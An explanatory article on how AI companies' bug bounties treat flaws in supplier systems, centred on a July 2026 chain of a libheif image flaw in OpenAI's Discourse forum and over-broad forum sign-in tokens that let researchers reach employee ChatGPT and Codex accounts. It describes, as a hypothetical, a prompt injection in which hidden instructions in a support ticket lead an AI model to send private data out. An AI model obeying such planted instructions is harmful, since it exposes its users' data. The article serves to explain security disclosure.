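# How AI companies' bug bounties treat flaws in their suppliers' systems

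## Bug bounties and the systems an AI company does not own

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws under published rules. The finder tells the company about a flaw before telling anyone else, and the company fixes it and pays the finder. Many AI companies now run bug bounties. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has advertised rewards of $200 to $6,500 per flaw, with a maximum of $20,000. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also runs a public bounty.

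Much of the software AI companies rely on is made or run by others. One supplier may host the customer forum, another may count visitors to the website, and volunteers may maintain the software library that passes data between servers. An attacker who gets in through one of these can sometimes reach the same accounts as one who breaks into the company directly. But the company usually cannot change the supplier's code, and it may have no right to authorize outsiders to test it.

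### From report to payment

The company first publishes its rules. The most important for a finder is the scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw for which the company permits testing, pays, or both. The finder tests something in scope and writes a report that explains how to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports with too little detail to reproduce the flaw. It asks for a working demonstration, says it may close theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI models, and promises to acknowledge each submission within three business days.

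Many companies leave the first reading of bug reports to a platform. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two of the best known, publish companies' rules, receive the reports and, for customers who buy the service, check each report before the company's own staff spend time on it, a step the platforms call triage. According to Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023), triage staff first check whether the report is in scope, then whether somebody has already submitted it, and then try to replicate the finder's steps. They also filter out bugs that don't affect security. Many reports go no further than triage. *Submission states & close reasons*, from a third platform, Intigriti, lists the grounds on which triage staff may close a report: duplicate, informative, spam, out of scope or not applicable.

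Duplicate reports cause trouble because normally only one finder gets paid. Anthropic pays for the first report it can fully reproduce, and it pays once for several flaws that share an underlying cause. Bugcrowd's *Assigning Submission Statuses* makes an exception when the company has already marked a flaw as resolved but a finder can still reproduce it. The new report then counts as unique, since the finder has in effect got round the repair.

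Severity largely determines how much a bounty pays. OpenAI bases its initial rating on Bugcrowd's own taxonomy but may raise or lower it, and it pays nothing for flaws rated P5, or "informational." Much of the security industry also uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach it and how much damage follows. Bugcrowd added support for CVSS version 4.0 in April 2026. The base CVSS score describes the flaw itself, so it is the same for every company that runs the affected software, even if one stands to lose far more than another.

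The decision then goes back to the company. In Bugcrowd's process for customers, a member of the company's staff validates the report again, confirms its priority and marks it "unresolved", which can send a ticket straight to the developers. Bugcrowd then suggests a payment at the market rate, which the company can adjust. The company can therefore pay before the flaw is repaired. Bugcrowd's engineers will retest the flaw after the repair if the company asks.

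The sequence works only if the developers who receive the ticket can fix the problem, and they often can't when the flaw is in a supplier's system.

### Programmes that do not pay

A company can also invite reports without promising money, through a vulnerability disclosure programme, which is a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* lists five parts of such a programme: a statement of purpose, the scope, a safe harbour, the process for submitting a report, and how the company will evaluate it. The safe harbour is the company's promise not to take legal action against finders who keep to its rules. It matters because many countries define illegal hacking so broadly that someone who merely reports a flaw found by accident may be at risk, according to HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.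 Finders in these programmes typically get thanks and public recognition, or perhaps a T-shirt.

HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* adds that a disclosure programme can cover more systems than a bounty, which usually has fixed targets and reward tiers. HackerOne sells both, so this is partly a sales argument, but the reasoning seems sound. A company commits to much less by accepting reports about a system than by offering to pay for them, so a disclosure programme can include systems that the company wants to hear about but does not control.

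*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers the policies of 264 firms that build products with substantial AI capabilities. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. The remaining 21 firms gave little more than an email address. Thirty-five of the firms with bounties ran them without a platform.

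The same study suggests that these policies rarely address suppliers. Piao and colleagues extracted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from the policies, and only five concerned the supply chain, meaning the outside software and services that go into a product. Firms treated four of these as in scope and one as out of scope. The count covers only passages about AI, so it misses any general clause on third-party services, and the policies probably cover suppliers more than these five mentions suggest.

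Reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts or series of prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, form a large class and follow a separate route. Piao and colleagues found eleven mentions of jailbreaks in the policies, and only three treated them as eligible. OpenAI's stated reason is that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Anthropic asks finders to email jailbreaks to a different address. OpenAI (2026) also opened a public bounty for safety and abuse risks in March of that year, but left out jailbreaks and runs occasional private campaigns for particular harms instead. Jailbreaks are not the subject here because they concern how the company's own model behaves and seldom raise the question of who owns the faulty system.

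### Five kinds of system

A company's options for dealing with a reported flaw depend partly on who wrote the system, whose machines run it and who can change it. An AI company's systems fall into five kinds based on these three factors.

| Kind of system | Who wrote it | Where it runs | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own code | The company | Usually on the company's servers | The company |
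| A supplier's or open-source component on the company's servers | A supplier, or the maintainers of an open-source project | On the company's servers | The supplier or maintainers issue the repair; the company installs it |
| A supplier-hosted service under the company's name | A supplier | On the supplier's servers | The supplier; the company controls its own settings and sign-in |
| A supplier that holds company data or credentials | A supplier | On the supplier's servers | The supplier; the company controls what it hands over |
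| Outside tools connected to the AI product | Any outside developer | On the developer's servers or the user's computer | The developer; the company controls what its product lets the tool do |

The company's own code is the easy case, and it includes some things that look like outside tools. Anthropic designed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for two-way connections between AI applications and sources of data. An MCP server is a program that gives a model access to another service. Anthropic wrote one for Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their code, and the security firm Cyata found three flaws in it. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*, Anthropic fixed them in December 2025. Each flaw has a CVE identifier (one is CVE-2025-68145),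 a public catalogue number that lets people who run the software confirm they are discussing the same flaw.

A company can run a component on its own servers without having written it. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library through which its servers fetched stored user data over a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive another user's data. OpenAI had just changed its server in a way that caused a spike in cancellations. The same bug may have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added its own check that the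 returned data matched the user who had requested it.

Shared components also make zero-days more serious. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers or the public know about before a patch exists, so one in a shared component exposes every firm that runs it at once, and none can install an update to fix it. Some companies use the term more loosely. Anthropic, for example, also applies it to flaws whose official patch is only days old.

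Supplier-hosted services are the most likely to mislead outsiders, because the page carries the AI company's name but runs on the supplier's servers. OpenAI's community forum is one example. CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* reported that the security firm Hacktron announced in September 2026 that it had taken control of the forum through a flaw in software from the supplier, Discourse, and that OpenAI responded on its own side by limiting what the forum's sign-in tokens permitted.

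Some suppliers stay out of public view and only hold things that belong to the AI company. Mixpanel measured visits to the website where OpenAI's business customers manage their accounts. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and exported data that included the names and email addresses of some OpenAI customers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) states that "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems". By the company's account that is correct, so testing OpenAI's servers would not have found the weakness. OpenAI did control which data it sent to Mixpanel and whether it kept using the firm, and it stopped using Mixpanel after the incident.

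A supplier may also hold access to the product itself. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, after guessing its location with the help of information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

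An AI company's relationship with the makers of outside tools is the loosest of these, since it may have no contract with them. Suppose a firm that sells ticketing software offers an MCP server so that its customers' AI assistants can read and answer support tickets. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker files a ticket containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends the attacker private data. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of such attacks on its agents if they work at least half the time, but anyone testing for MCP risks must respect the terms of service of the third parties involved. The ticketing firm could filter the tickets, and the AI company could make its assistant ask the user before sending anything out, so it is not obvious which of them should be considered the flaw's owner.

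### Supplier-side and company-side flaws

Who has something to repair, then, depends on the flaw rather than the kind of system. Only the supplier or maintainer can properly repair a supplier-side flaw. A company-side flaw lies in the AI company's own code, its settings or the trust it places in a supplier, and the company can repair it without waiting for anyone. Open-source code makes this distinction a little less clear, because the company may write the patch itself, as OpenAI did in 2023, but the maintainers still have to release it before other users benefit.

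A single attack can need one flaw of each sort. Suppose an AI company called Larkfield rents its help centre from a supplier called Deskwell. The help centre runs on Deskwell's servers but under Larkfield's web domain, and customers enter it with their Larkfield login. This is called single sign-on, because one login opens several services, with the company's login system confirming the user's identity to each. After the login, the customer's browser keeps a session token, a string of characters that it sends with every request in place of the password. Anyone who copies the token can act as that customer until it expires or Larkfield cancels it.

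Deskwell lets customers attach pictures to their questions, but its software fails to remove program code from one picture format. If an attacker posts a question with a picture that contains code, the code runs in the browser of any other customer who opens the question, as if it were part of the help centre. This attack is called cross-site scripting. By itself, it lets the attacker do little more than tamper with help pages. But Larkfield keeps the session token for its main product in a cookie that code on any page under its domain can read, so the attacker's code can copy the token and the attacker can use it to open the customer's private chats.

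Both firms have something to fix, so a finder who writes to only one leaves the other's flaw unreported. Deskwell's repair would stop this attack, but a later flaw in any service on the domain could still expose the token. Larkfield could restrict the cookie the same afternoon without asking Deskwell, which would protect the chats from this route but leave Deskwell's other customers exposed.

Something similar happened in November 2025 at Mintlify, which hosts documentation for other companies, often on those companies' own domains. Han Wang, a co-founder, explained that Mintlify had failed to confine uploaded files to the customer who uploaded them, so an attacker could upload a malicious picture and load it on another customer's domain. The flaw was the same for every customer, but the risk depended on how each had set up its domains and cookies. Those most at risk had put their documentation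 on the same domain as an application with login cookies, or had scoped their cookies too broadly. Customers who used separate domains and narrowly scoped cookies were not at risk.

Companies sometimes acknowledge their own part in a security incident that began with outside software. On March 31, 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used open-source library, and an automated process that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious version. That process had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the attackers had probably failed to steal the certificate, but replaced it anyway. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) identifies OpenAI's own configuration as the root cause. The process accepted whatever code currently carried a certain label instead of one fixed version, and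 it set no minimum age for new packages.

"Root cause" is too strong here, since the attack also needed the poisoned library, but the weakness on the company's side did contribute. Six weeks later, a similar attack through another library, TanStack, reached two OpenAI employees' devices, and the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the company had been rolling out tighter package settings since the Axios incident and that these two devices had not yet received them. According to OpenAI, those settings would have prevented the devices from downloading the malicious package, even though the supplier had been compromised.

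## The July 2026 entry into OpenAI accounts through its community forum

On July 25, 2026, three security researchers got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, through one of those accounts, reached the company's private code. They combined a flaw in the supplier-hosted software behind OpenAI's community forum with a weakness in OpenAI's own sign-in. The researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, work for Hacktron, a small firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

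The researchers are the main source for the case. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), written under their online handles, gives an almost hour-by-hour timeline that much of the press coverage repeats. Hacktron sells security testing and gains from a dramatic story. OpenAI has publicly confirmed the repair on its side, but claims about what the researchers did and didn't look at once inside rest largely on their word.

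### Taking over the forum

Hacktron had spent a few months looking for flaws at leading AI companies. Its *Security research & insights* lists an earlier flaw in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, that let attackers steal login tokens through a weakness on an OpenAI subdomain.

The forum interested the team because visitors can log in to it with their OpenAI accounts. If OpenAI trusted the forum too much, whoever controlled it might be able to reach other OpenAI services. To test this, the researchers first had to take control of the forum. They had looked at Discourse, the software it runs on, before and considered its own code a hard target, so they turned to the outside components it relies on.

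On July 23 they began with picture uploads. Discourse's usual tool for checking pictures can't read HEIF, the default format for iPhone photos, so Discourse passed HEIF files to ImageMagick, a common image-conversion program. ImageMagick relies on libheif, an open-source library, to decode the format. The forum's copy of libheif had a heap overflow, a memory flaw through which a malformed picture could make the library write data outside the space reserved for it. A skilled attacker can sometimes use such a flaw to run commands of their choice on the server, which is called remote code execution.

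The maintainers of libheif had already fixed the flaw, but the fix had not reached the forum. Discourse builds its software on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that keeps users on older, stable releases of each program and copies security fixes back into them, a practice called backporting. KIberblick's *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto* (2026), which compared Hacktron's account with the published advisories, found that Debian 12 and 13 both still shipped vulnerable versions of libheif at the time of the attack.

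Debian probably lacked the repair because the people who backport security fixes had overlooked it. According to rootxharsh and colleagues, the code's maintainers had changed the faulty part the year before without documenting the change as a security fix. KIberblick dates the fix to May 2026, when the flaw's public record, CVE-2026-32882, appeared and listed 1.22.0 as the repaired version. The two dates could both be right if the maintainers changed the code in 2025 and only later recognised that they had closed a security hole. Even if the fix dates from May, it had been public for two months by the July entry, so the flaw was not a zero-day in the usual sense.

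Between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on July 25, the researchers used a specially crafted image to gain remote code execution and administrator rights on the forum.

### From the forum to OpenAI's private code

So far the researchers had entered only a system that Discourse ran. Any further access depended on the sign-in tokens that OpenAI issued to people who logged in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI'daki güvenlik açığı, Claude ile keşfedildi*, relaying American press reports, says that the researchers found credentials that also worked for ChatGPT, including some that belonged to OpenAI employees.

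OpenAI has not publicly described this flaw, as The Hacker News (2026) noted. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said in a statement carried by CNA that the company had narrowed the permissions on the forum's sign-in tokens and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. The fix suggests that a token that should only have let someone post on the forum also opened their ChatGPT account and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Hacktron, anyone who logged in to the forum was exposed, whether or not they worked at OpenAI.

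The flaws combined much as they do in the Larkfield example, except that Hacktron's researchers controlled the server itself and did not have to wait for customers to open a page.

The researchers needed no further flaw for the last step. One of the employees had connected Codex to GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its private code, so that the agent could work on that code. The researchers used that employee's Codex to open a pull request in OpenAI's main internal repository. A pull request is a proposed code change that other programmers normally review before it takes effect. This one was harmless and let the researchers prove they had access without reading anything sensitive.

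The researchers could probably have gone further. ChatGPT and Codex users can also connect services such as Slack and email, and rootxharsh and colleagues said the range of what they could theoretically have reached was huge. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist*, a website about the firm's wider research on libheif, lists a "dump of OpenAI private repositories" first among the things the bug "could have allowed". However, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*, the researchers said they had neither studied nor downloaded OpenAI's source code.

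All of this took less than 72 hours, from the first look at the picture uploads on July 23 to the pull request on the afternoon of July 25.

### What Claude contributed

The researchers used two of Anthropic's models. They first gave Claude Opus 4.8 a packaged copy of Discourse and asked it to inspect the installed version of libheif for security problems. It found that some security fixes were missing. But finding a memory flaw is often much easier than exploiting it, and Opus 4.8 struggled over several sessions to produce a working attack.

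Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, while the researchers were still stuck. They ran the new model in a loop against their own copy of Discourse, and it produced a working attack within about three hours, according to CNA. They took over OpenAI's forum the next morning. Without the new model, they might still have succeeded, but probably not that weekend.

The researchers did the rest of the work, which included choosing OpenAI, guessing that the forum's login might lead further, and picking image handling as the way in. Tom's Hardware reported that they uploaded the picture and carried out the remaining steps by hand. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, also separates the model's part from the researchers' and argues that headlines about Claude obscured an ordinary failure to manage suppliers and logins. That seems broadly right, although a model noticed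 the missing fix, and a human reviewer might have taken much longer to do so.

The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the team had a "special version" of Claude available to "qualified cybersecurity practitioners", according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. Such versions relax some of the restrictions that make the model refuse this kind of work. The team did not use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's more capable restricted model. Pedhapati described the team as just three people with Claude and Codex subscriptions, in remarks that Cumhuriyet relayed. This somewhat understates their advantages, because an ordinary subscriber trying the same thing might have met more refusals and would probably have lacked the team's experience.

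Even so, the researchers estimated that the work on OpenAI and Discourse took only a few days for an AI agent and a few hours of human time. The figure of "less than $3,000" in some coverage is for two months of research by three people on libheif at several companies, including the entry into OpenAI.

After the Discourse finding, the team widened its research by asking how many other products relied on the same library. Hacktron reports ways to run code through image uploads at Slack and Meta, in GitHub Enterprise and in Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for this work. They now recommend libheif 1.23.2 or later, since some versions after 1.22.0 have further flaws. A company that installed only the fix for CVE-2026-32882 could therefore still be vulnerable.

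Few of the companies seem to have noticed the testing. The researchers said they sent thousands of pictures and repeatedly crashed image processors, but they knew of only one company, Shopify, that had detected them.

### The reports and the repairs

According to the timeline from rootxharsh and colleagues, they submitted their first report to OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd between 08:00 and 10:00 UTC on July 25, after confirming that the forum flaw affected other OpenAI products. Between 13:30 and 15:30 they entered the employee accounts, opened the pull request and added this evidence to the report. They also messaged friends at OpenAI on X, and they stopped testing at about 15:30. Some news stories give a slightly different order. Tom's Hardware, for example, says the researchers opened the pull request before reporting the flaws.

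The most intrusive part of the test therefore came several hours after the first report, through access that began with a system OpenAI's programme excluded. It may also have helped OpenAI see how serious the problem was, since a pull request inside its own repository is hard to dismiss as theoretical.

OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49 UTC the same day. Hacktron's figure of roughly 14 hours, counted from the initial submission, fits the timeline. The report was submitted within a two-hour window, so the interval was between about 13 and 15 hours. Counted from the evidence of employee access, OpenAI took between seven and nine and a half hours. CNA attributes the 14-hour figure to OpenAI and The Hacker News attributes it to Hacktron, while the quoted part of Pusateri's statement includes no time. The best evidence for the 14-hour figure is the researchers' record of OpenAI's reply.

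That fix covered only OpenAI's side. The researchers also reported the image flaw to Discourse on Saturday, July 25, through Discourse's own programme on HackerOne. Discourse replied on Sunday, had a fix ready on Monday and published an advisory on Tuesday, July 28. It also began running image processing in a sandbox, a confined environment that limits what a program can reach if an attacker takes it over. The sandbox is arguably the more valuable repair, given how many other flaws the researchers later found in libheif.

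Discourse could install the fix for the customers it hosts, including OpenAI. The many other organisations that run Discourse on their own servers had to install it themselves. rootxharsh and colleagues warned them to rebuild the whole installation, because the usual update through the web interface might leave the old copy of libheif in place.

As with Larkfield and Deskwell, both firms needed to make repairs. OpenAI's repair protected ChatGPT accounts, and Discourse's protected the forum and Discourse's other customers.

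The public record for the image flaw, CVE-2026-32882, gives it a CVSS score of 7.1, according to KIberblick, while TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026) reports that Discourse rated it 8.8. A base score depends on the scorer's judgement of what the flaw allows. Discourse was presumably scoring its effect in forum software, where a user could take control of the server by uploading a picture. The library doesn't run a server on its own, so its score may reflect a more general estimate of the harm.

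OpenAI marked the report as resolved on September 1 and paid $6,500, the top of its advertised ordinary range. In a comment that the researchers published, OpenAI said that its programme explicitly excluded testing against the forum and that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". Hacktron had little reason to invent a comment that distances OpenAI from half of Hacktron's work. The comment doesn't name the sign-in flaw, but the payment was almost certainly for it, since it was the only weakness in the chain that OpenAI identified as its own.

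The table lists the flaws by owner. It leaves out ImageMagick and the connection between Codex and GitHub, which both seem to have worked as their makers intended.

| Flaw | Owner | Who received a report | Who repaired it, and when | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flaw in libheif | The libheif maintainers | Unknown | The maintainers, in 2025 or by May 2026 (accounts differ) | Unknown |
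| Missing repair in Debian's libheif package | Debian | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vulnerable libheif in Discourse's image uploads | Discourse | Discourse, through HackerOne, on July 25; OpenAI also learned of the forum flaw that day | Discourse; fix ready July 27, advisory July 28 | Unknown |
| Forum sign-in that led to ChatGPT and Codex accounts | OpenAI | OpenAI, through Bugcrowd, on July 25 | OpenAI, confirmed July 25 | OpenAI, $6,500 on September 1 |

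The Debian row is the most troubling. Discourse could protect its own users by replacing the old library, but other software built on the same Debian package would have stayed exposed until Debian updated the package or that software's developers replaced the library themselves.

Trent puts most of the blame on OpenAI and says a competent security programme should have prevented the episode. This argument is strong for the ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI decided what a forum token could open, and it narrowed those permissions within a day of learning about the problem, which suggests that the forum hadn't needed them. The argument is weaker for the image flaw, because OpenAI could not install a new version of libheif on Discourse's servers and may not have known which version they were running. It could perhaps have asked Discourse, but few customers ask a supplier about a component three layers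 down.

### The partnership of November 2026

The story became public on September 18. OpenAI later hired Hacktron, the firm that had broken in, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) dates the announcement to November 6. Hacktron's researchers will look for vulnerabilities alongside OpenAI's engineers, first in connections with third-party services. Zayne Zhang, Hacktron's chief executive, writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that they also get broader access to OpenAI's most advanced models through a scheme called Daybreak Red. Zhang presents the arrangement as a continuation of the firm's work in OpenAI's bug bounty.

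The partnership is part of a broader push. Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced improvements to its bug bounty and a security sprint with another outside firm, Cathedral.

The choice of subject seems connected to the events of July. OpenAI's bounty had excluded the forum, and the company deliberately did not reward the work against Discourse, yet it has now asked the same researchers to work with it on an announced focus, the connections between its systems and other firms'. A private arrangement gives OpenAI more control than an open bounty does, since it can decide who tests, when, and how far they go. But OpenAI can permit testing only of its own end of each connection. Hacktron's researchers would presumably still need a supplier's agreement to test its servers as thoroughly as they tested the forum's.

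## Deciding which systems are in scope

A company can define its bounty's scope in two basic ways. It can publish a list of assets, such as web addresses, apps and code repositories, and let finders test only those. Or it can set a rule based on effect, so that any flaw that demonstrably harms the company's service is in scope, whichever system the flaw is in.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, lists its chat product and login system as in scope but not the help centre it rents from Deskwell. A report about the picture flaw in Deskwell's software is then out of scope, even though an attacker can use the flaw to open customers' private chats. Under a rule based on effect, the report would be in scope because the finder can show that the attack reaches the chats.

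Programmes often define scope by both system and effect. OpenAI tells finders to test only in-scope systems, but it judges problems with its models' output by their effect. These are normally ineligible for a reward unless they have a "directly verifiable security impact on an in-scope service".

### What each approach costs and misses

A list of in-scope systems makes triage quick. Staff can close a report if the address in it isn't on the list, before anyone spends an hour reproducing the flaw. Finders can also check the list before they start testing. The company can confirm that it has the right to let outsiders test each system listed.

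Keeping the list of in-scope systems current can take a lot of work. The revision history of Microsoft's *M365 Bounty Program*, which covers the online versions of products such as Outlook and Teams, lists at least eight revisions to the domains or products in scope between June 2019 and January 2025. Microsoft removed www.office.com in September 2020 and put it back less than five months later. In October 2026, it began defining the scope by service instead of by domain. The scope also includes supporting resources that are core to a listed service, such as an address that the service's user interface calls in the background. Microsoft doesn't explain the change, but a service usually keeps its name when its addresses change, so the new list should need fewer corrections.

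A list leaves out anything nobody thought to include. It can also mislead triage staff when a flaw involves two systems. For example, someone who finds that code on Larkfield's help pages can read the chat product's token will probably give the help centre's address as the location. Staff who go by that address may close the report, even though the faulty cookie is Larkfield's.

A rule based on effect avoids that mistake but makes triage much harder. Staff can't tell whether a report is in scope until they have followed the attack from the first faulty system to the company's own service. If part of the route runs through a supplier's server, staff may have no more right to test that server than the finder had. The rule also invites more reports, and a well-known AI company already gets plenty of attention from bug hunters, as the title of The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers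 looking for bugs* indicates.

Rules based on effect may also encourage finders to go too far, because a finder who must demonstrate harm has a reason to continue until the harm is obvious. Hacktron's most intrusive step at OpenAI came hours after its first report. To limit this, Anthropic asks finders not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists, and OpenAI requires them to stop testing and report immediately if they find other people's data. Both rules are sensible, but finders must still judge how much proof the triage staff will want.

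Some serious flaws don't affect the company's service. The attacker who took OpenAI customers' details from Mixpanel did not need to access OpenAI's servers. A rule that counts only harm to the company's online services could exclude such a flaw, so the rule should also cover harm to users and their data.

### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers internet-facing systems "owned, operated, or controlled by us", including Anthropic's domain and related subdomains. It excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain", and tells finders to follow that third party's own disclosure rules.

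Anthropic's wording is unusually clear about supplier-hosted services. A finder who sees Anthropic's name in a web address can't assume permission to test the page. But because of the word "or", a system shared by several firms can be both included and excluded. For example, Deskwell owns and operates Larkfield's help centre, while Larkfield controls its settings. A help centre like that would fit both the inclusion and the exclusion, and the exclusion presumably takes precedence. Read literally, the exclusion would even remove a company's own code from scope if it ran on a cloud provider's machines, though Anthropic presumably doesn't intend that.

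Misconfigurations of Anthropic's own systems remain in scope. A forum sign-in that gave too much access would therefore probably count, if the finder could demonstrate the flaw without testing the forum's server.

The policy text of Anthropic's public bounty lacks this exclusion for third parties' systems. It asks finders to test "Anthropic's systems" and relies on a separate definition of which assets are core. Anthropic's separate unpaid disclosure programme on HackerOne had the exclusion, but Anthropic (2026) closed that programme on May 7, 2026, and sent finders to the bounty. The older policy on Anthropic's website still has the exclusion and links to the same submission form that Anthropic now gives to finders from the closed programme, so two finders can use the same form after reading different rules about suppliers.

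Anthropic's bug bounty separates core products from non-core ones and treats new features in beta or research preview as non-core for their first month. It also treats a flaw in GitHub Actions, small programs that run automatically when someone changes code on GitHub, as non-core unless the finder shows that the flaw affects a core asset. These flaws are therefore classified by their effect, although the scope otherwise depends on a list.

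Three of the bounty's exclusions matter for outside software:

- Dependency hijacking. Anthropic doesn't define the term, but it normally means getting a company's systems to download a malicious package in place of one they rely on. There is a good reason to discourage such tests, since a finder may have to publish a hostile package where strangers could download it. However, a broad reading could also exclude company-side flaws. OpenAI's loose package settings, which let in the malicious version of Axios, were a weakness that a finder could have reported without publishing anything.
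- Widely publicized zero-days with no patch, or with a patch less than 30 days old. This gives the company time to update and spares it a rush of identical reports. Another line in the same policy promises case-by-case awards for public zero-days whose patch is less than seven days old, so the treatment of a very recent patch is unclear.
- Missing security flags on cookies. One of these flags, HttpOnly, stops code on a page from reading the cookie. Larkfield's cookie lacks it, and a triage worker could close a report about that cookie under this exclusion if the finder didn't also show how an attacker could use it.

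Anthropic partly deals with the cookie problem by letting finders combine several flaws in one report when that is needed to show the impact. But a finder who respects the limits on suppliers' systems may have only the cookie to report.

### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI's April 2023 announcement of its bounty invited reports of flaws "in our systems", but the detailed scope went further. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* lists OpenAI's third-party corporate accounts among the targets. Naraine reports in *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Ready to Pay Hackers for Security Flaws* that this target concerned confidential company information that might be exposed through suppliers such as Google Workspace, Asana, Trello, Jira, Zendesk, Salesforce and Stripe.

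The target gave researchers a way to report OpenAI's own flaws on a supplier's servers, which few scopes mention. For example, if an OpenAI employee had accidentally made an internal Trello board public, a report of it would presumably have counted, and OpenAI could have fixed the problem by changing the board's settings. The target didn't obviously invite anyone to attack Trello's own software. According to TechTarget, OpenAI excluded attacks with stolen or leaked credentials and flaws involving dormant open-source projects.

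Accounts of the launch disagree about plugins, the add-ons that then connected ChatGPT to outside services. Naraine reports that third-party plugins were in scope. Security Affairs reports that OpenAI's plugins and those that users created themselves were in scope, but plugins developed by other people were not. The second account is more detailed and fits OpenAI's general rule against testing other firms' systems, so it is probably correct.

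It is unclear whether the programme still includes the target for third-party corporate accounts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) names ChatGPT, Codex and the API Platform, through which developers use OpenAI's models, as examples of core products after the November 2026 update. Core products earn the larger rewards, but other systems may also be in scope. OpenAI says the community forum was explicitly out of scope when Hacktron tested it.

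OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, addresses outside tools more directly and accepts problems that may not count as ordinary security flaws. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that researchers may look for abuse risks in products that act for the user or read data as the user, including Codex, the Atlas browser and connectors. A connector links ChatGPT to another service, such as an email account. OpenAI also accepts reports of flaws in connectors and MCP integrators that someone could abuse to cause material harm.

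The rule that MCP tests must respect third parties' terms of service limits what finders can learn. If the ticketing firm in the earlier example forbids security testing, a finder might not be allowed to plant hidden instructions in a ticket there, even from their own account. They could plant the instructions on their own MCP server instead, but that would only test how OpenAI's assistant handles hostile text, not whether the ticketing firm filters it out.

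OpenAI may move a report between its safety and security bounties "depending on scope and ownership", so a report sent to the wrong one won't necessarily be rejected. Flaws that let users exceed their permissions go to the security bounty. For safety problems outside the listed categories, OpenAI may consider flaws that have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This is close to a rule based on effect, but it also requires that someone can fix the flaw. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a flaw that only an outside developer can fix meets this requirement.

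### Microsoft's "In Scope by Default"

Microsoft has gone furthest towards defining scope by a flaw's effect. Its *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* makes a critical flaw eligible for a bounty if it has a "direct and demonstrable impact" on Microsoft's online services, whether the code belongs to Microsoft, another firm or an open-source project. Previously, each eligible product had its own defined scope. New services now come into scope as soon as Microsoft releases them. Tom Gallagher, who leads engineering at Microsoft's security response centre, announced the changes at the Black Hat Europe conference in December 2025.

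Gallagher argues that attackers don't care who owns the code they exploit, and that flaws often appear "at the seams where components interact". This is a strong reason to want reports of such flaws, but a weaker reason to let finders test everything an attacker might use, since a system's owner may object even to well-intentioned tests.

Microsoft's detailed bounty rules for Microsoft 365, revised in October 2026, include third-party and open-source components in the listed services if the finder demonstrates a qualifying impact. The rules exclude third parties that host sites under Microsoft's subdomains, and Microsoft doesn't offer bounties under this programme for related community forums. The rules also exclude dependency confusion, in which a company's tools fetch a public package that has the same name as a private one.

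These limits are compatible with "In Scope by Default" because Microsoft has more control over code it runs itself than over a supplier's servers. When Microsoft runs another firm's code on its own servers, it can permit tests there, and it can isolate or replace the code if the other firm is slow to repair it. It can't count on being able to do either on a supplier's servers. A report that falls outside the Microsoft 365 programme may still earn an award under the company's Standard Award Policy.

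The table compares the programmes across the five kinds of system introduced earlier. "No clause" means the policy, or the published account of it, doesn't address that kind of system.

| Programme and date of text | Company's own code | Outside component on company servers | Supplier-hosted service | Supplier holding data or credentials | Connected outside tools |
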